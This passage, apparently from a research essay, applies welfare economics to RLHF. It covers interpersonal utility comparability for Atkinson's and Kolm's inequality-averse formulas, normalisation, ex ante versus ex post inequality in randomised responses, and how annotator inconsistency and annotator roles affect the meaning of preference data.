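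Equal-length types can cause the opposite error by hiding that one person gains much more than another from a response they both like. A wrong unit, unlike a wrong zero, also distorts average utility. Suppose one response gives half the annotators a gain of 2, and another gives the other half a gain of 1.5. The first has the higher average gain, but doubling the second group's unit turns 1.5 into 3 and reverses the ranking.

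### What Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas require

Economists work out how much comparability a welfare function needs by specifying which changes to people's utility numbers make no real difference, then looking for welfare functions whose rankings stay the same under those changes. Amartya Sen laid the foundations of this general method in 1970, and Kevin Roberts studied it systematically in 1980. The next table summarises results that d'Aspremont and Gevers collect.

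| Changes that make no real difference | Welfare functions that remain |
|---|---|
| Adding a separate constant to each person's utilities | Weighted sums |
| Multiplying each person's utilities by a separate positive number | Weighted products |
| Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number | Atkinson's family |
| Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities | Kolm's family |
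| Making both of these common changes | Averages that give more weight to people who rank lower |

All five results assume that small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking, that the Pareto principle holds, and that the ranking of two responses depends only on people's utilities for those two. The results about products and about multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number also require positive utilities. The results in the bottom three rows also assume that people count alike, that the transfer principle holds, and that people unaffected by a choice do not influence it as long as nobody's rank changes. They also allow the plain average and versions of Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas that give extra weight to lower ranks. The original formulas have no rank weights.

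The results for Atkinson's and Kolm's families build on *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1982). Both formulas need a zero and a unit that everyone shares. Atkinson's also depends on where that zero lies, and Kolm's on how large the unit is. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) names some of these requirements. A level comparison is a judgement of whether one person's welfare is at least as high as another's, and a zero comparison is a judgement of whether someone's welfare is positive, zero or negative. Both formulas need level comparisons, but only Atkinson's needs zero comparisons.

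Under the Bradley–Terry model with equal noise, choices put everyone's utilities in a common unit but leave each person's zero arbitrary. This is the case in the top row, where the only welfare functions left are weighted sums, which have no inequality aversion. Shirali and colleagues' theorem about rankings consistent with people's preferences leads to much the same conclusion. Bargaining over gains avoids this conclusion by violating one of the assumptions, because the ranking of two responses then depends on a third, the reference.

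If choices contain no errors, each person's unit is arbitrary too. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a paper on sharing cuts in electricity generation, cites a result by Sen and others that no continuous welfare function meets the standard conditions in this case. A rule that always follows the same person's preferences would in fact meet the conditions the paper lists, but no rule that treats people alike can. The paper also describes full comparability as hard to justify for households without careful calibration of what energy is worth to each customer.

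### For and against normalising

One response to these difficulties is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities so that their best outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0, then adds them up. It needs no outside information about whose feelings are stronger, and it gives everyone the same range, much as an election gives everyone one vote. Unlike the Borda count, it preserves the relative sizes of each person's utility differences.

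Normalising everyone's utilities to the same range can hide differences in how much people have at stake. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a utility of 10 for the poorer students, who are 20% of users, and −1 for everyone else. Leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. If these are the only two responses, normalising gives both groups a range of 1. Each poorer student's gain then counts the same as each other user's loss, and the decision becomes a majority vote that the poorer students lose by 80 to 20.

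Another objection, from Kenneth Arrow, is that adding an option everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. Suppose 60% of annotators have utilities of 10 for response Y and 9 for response X, while the other 40% have 2 for Y and 10 for X. If the list contains only X and Y, the normalised averages are 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, so Y wins. Adding a page of gibberish worth 0 to everyone changes the averages to 0.94 for X and 0.68 for Y, so X wins. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that this objection is weaker if the list always includes the worst outcome each person can imagine. But a language model's possible responses include no obvious worst one, so the developer would have to choose it.

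Another approach is to find an outside measure for the unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable if some common change, such as an extra unit of a particular good, raises everyone's utility by the same number. An RLHF developer could try to measure utility in seconds by asking annotators how much longer they would wait for the better response. But a minute may matter far more to one person than to another, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that a common unit measures what people literally feel. A common unit also fixes utilities only up to an additive constant, so the zeros remain unknown.

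Their theory helps to explain why established methods disagree. Harsanyi's sum of utilities, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities when people's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory. They differ only in their choice of common unit, which preferences alone do not settle.

Rough comparisons may sometimes be enough. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model in which some comparisons between people have a definite answer and others don't. In the running example, let $a$ be the unknown constant for annotators who dislike long answers. The two groups differ by $|a|$ under A and by $|a - 2|$ under B. Both responses have the same average, so anyone who accepts the transfer principle will prefer A if $a$ is below 1 and B if it is above 1. A developer with good evidence that the groups are about equally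 well off could choose A without knowing $a$ exactly.

### Before and after chance decides

Even if people's utilities share a zero and unit, a developer has to decide whether to measure inequality response by response or over everything a person receives. Someone who loses on one prompt may gain on others, and language models choose their responses partly at random.

The developer can work out each person's expected utility and apply the welfare function to those expectations. Alternatively, the developer can apply the welfare function to each possible outcome and average the results. Economists call these the ex ante and ex post approaches. For a policy $\pi$ and one prompt, the corresponding variances are

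$$V_{\text{ante}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u_i(y)]\big), \qquad V_{\text{post}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(u_i(y))\big]$$

In the linear model, let $\bar\phi$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses and $S$ their covariance matrix. Then

$$V_{\text{ante}} = \bar\phi^{\top} C\, \bar\phi, \qquad V_{\text{post}} = \bar\phi^{\top} C\, \bar\phi + \mathrm{tr}(CS)$$

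The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(CS)$, is large when the policy's responses vary in the ways that annotators disagree about. It is never negative, so the ex post variance is at least as large as the ex ante variance.

Suppose a model tosses a fair coin to choose between response B, with embedding $(2, 1)$, and a short answer with embedding $(2, -1)$. The half of annotators who like length get utility 3 from B and 1 from the short answer, and the other half get 1 from B and 3 from the short answer. Everyone has an expected utility of 2, so the ex ante variance is 0. Whichever way the coin lands, half the annotators get 3 and half get 1, so the ex post variance is 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the toss's welfare under Kolm's formula is 2 ex ante, the same as response A's, and 1.57 ex post, the same as B's.

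Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that such a toss seems fairer than giving one side the better outcome outright. The ex post version of Kolm's formula ranks the two equally, so inequality aversion doesn't necessarily answer the objection. With the plain average, averaging over people first gives the same result as averaging over chance first.

d’Aspremont and Gevers discuss an extended version of Diamond's example, in which an observer has to choose among three ways of benefiting two identical twins. Each gives an average of 0.5 units per twin.

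| Decision | Twins' utilities on heads | On tails | Ex ante variance | Ex post variance | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always benefit the same twin | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin for the benefit | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Toss to benefit both or neither | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many people would rank "both or neither" first, tossing a coin for a single benefit second, and always favouring the same twin last. The ex ante variance is the same for the first two options, and the ex post variance is the same for the last two. Averaging the two variances gives the intuitive ranking, although the example gives no reason to weight them equally.

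Researchers who apply welfare functions to AI disagree about which approach to use. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, take the ex post approach to a language model that has to guess what a user wants. They prove that the model never benefits from randomising, because the welfare of a random strategy is the average welfare of the responses it might give, and the best single response is at least as good as that average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the ex ante approach, applying a welfare function to the expected total reward of each party, such as a group of users. They argue that expected welfare can't ensure fairness because the welfare function isn't linear. The nonlinearity explains why the two approaches give different answers, but it doesn't show which is right. A coin toss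 can satisfy the ex ante approach perfectly and still leave half the users with the worse answer.

The number of prompts matters here. If a model tosses a fresh coin for each of $N$ similar prompts, the expected variance of people's average utilities is

$$V_{\text{ante}} + \frac{V_{\text{post}} - V_{\text{ante}}}{N}$$

In the coin example, the variance falls from 1 for a single prompt to 0.01 for 100 prompts. If the model always gives the long answer, the variance stays at 1, because the same people lose every time. A developer who measures inequality one response at a time would find the same inequality in both models.

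For routine questions of style, the ex ante approach seems more suitable, since people use a model often enough for luck to even out. It is less convincing when one bad answer can do lasting harm. Twenty well-formatted replies don't make up for a dangerous mistake about medication, but averaging a person's utilities assumes that they can.

A model that can find out what each user wants may not need to compromise. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom gets a utility of 1 from a different response and 0 from the other. Any fixed lottery between the responses averages 0.5, while a policy that recognises the types gives everyone 1. Park and colleagues study models that learn users' preferences by asking questions. They define a user's utility as the number of preferences the model gets right minus a penalty for each question, so utilities have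 a common zero and unit by definition. With data on 5,000 people's tastes in ten kinds of sushi and a penalty of 0.3 per question, the best number of questions rose from four without inequality aversion to nine at $\epsilon = 5$ and ten at $\epsilon = 10$.

### Whether choices express the annotator's own welfare

So far we have assumed that annotators choose what is better for themselves. But they may have no settled preference, or they may be judging what is best for someone else.

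Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable judgements in PRISM, whose participants sometimes rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. One seemed to come from a genuine but unsettled attitude. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the shares don't show how often ordinary feedback reflects no real preference.

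They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards, and the minimum to a reworded version. Less consistent annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared view. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

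Instability in annotators' answers can look like inequality because it makes their estimated utilities differ when their interests don't. If the errors are independent, splitting each person's answers in half removes the errors' effect on the variance, but not the effect of stable differences in how people understand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer with perfect consistency, and a developer would then mistake their different readings of the word for different interests.

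A defender of the usual models could reply that variable choices still contain information. Someone who picks A in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from relevant considerations, but not for answers that reflect no preference or that depend on wording. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

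Stable choices may not concern the annotator's welfare either. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and the spread of their answers means something different in each:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' views to new cases. Disagreement is mostly error, so penalising it would steer the model away from cases that annotators find hard to judge, whoever benefits from them.
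- **Evidence.** Annotators help to establish a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what the wider community thinks. In the first case, the spread reflects uncertainty. In the second, it reflects real differences of opinion, though not necessarily differences in who benefits.
- **Authority.** Annotators act as a representative group with some right to decide how the model behaves. The spread then resembles a divided vote, and whether to give a minority extra weight is a question of fairness and legitimacy.

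Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas require a different kind of answer from annotators, about how well a response serves them personally. The closest of Coyne's roles treats annotators as a representative sample whose answers are evidence of the community's preferences, but people can prefer a response for reasons unrelated to their own interests. For example, an annotator who rejects an offensive joke about another group may lose nothing by reading it, so counting that choice as a personal loss would assign the harm to the wrong person.

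The wording of the task can reduce the confusion. Coyne notes that asking which response best fits company policy encourages annotators to extend the designers' views, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an output invites them to exercise authority. To learn about welfare, a developer could ask people which answer they would rather have received to a question of their own. PRISM comes close, because its participants chose what to talk about. Contractors who rank answers to strangers' questions have to imagine someone else's interests.

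Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the most suitable role for each. A developer following this advice could apply an inequality penalty to length and tone, where annotators' reactions plausibly show how well a response would suit users like them. The same penalty would make little sense for factual accuracy, where a wide spread may only mean that some annotators missed a mistake.
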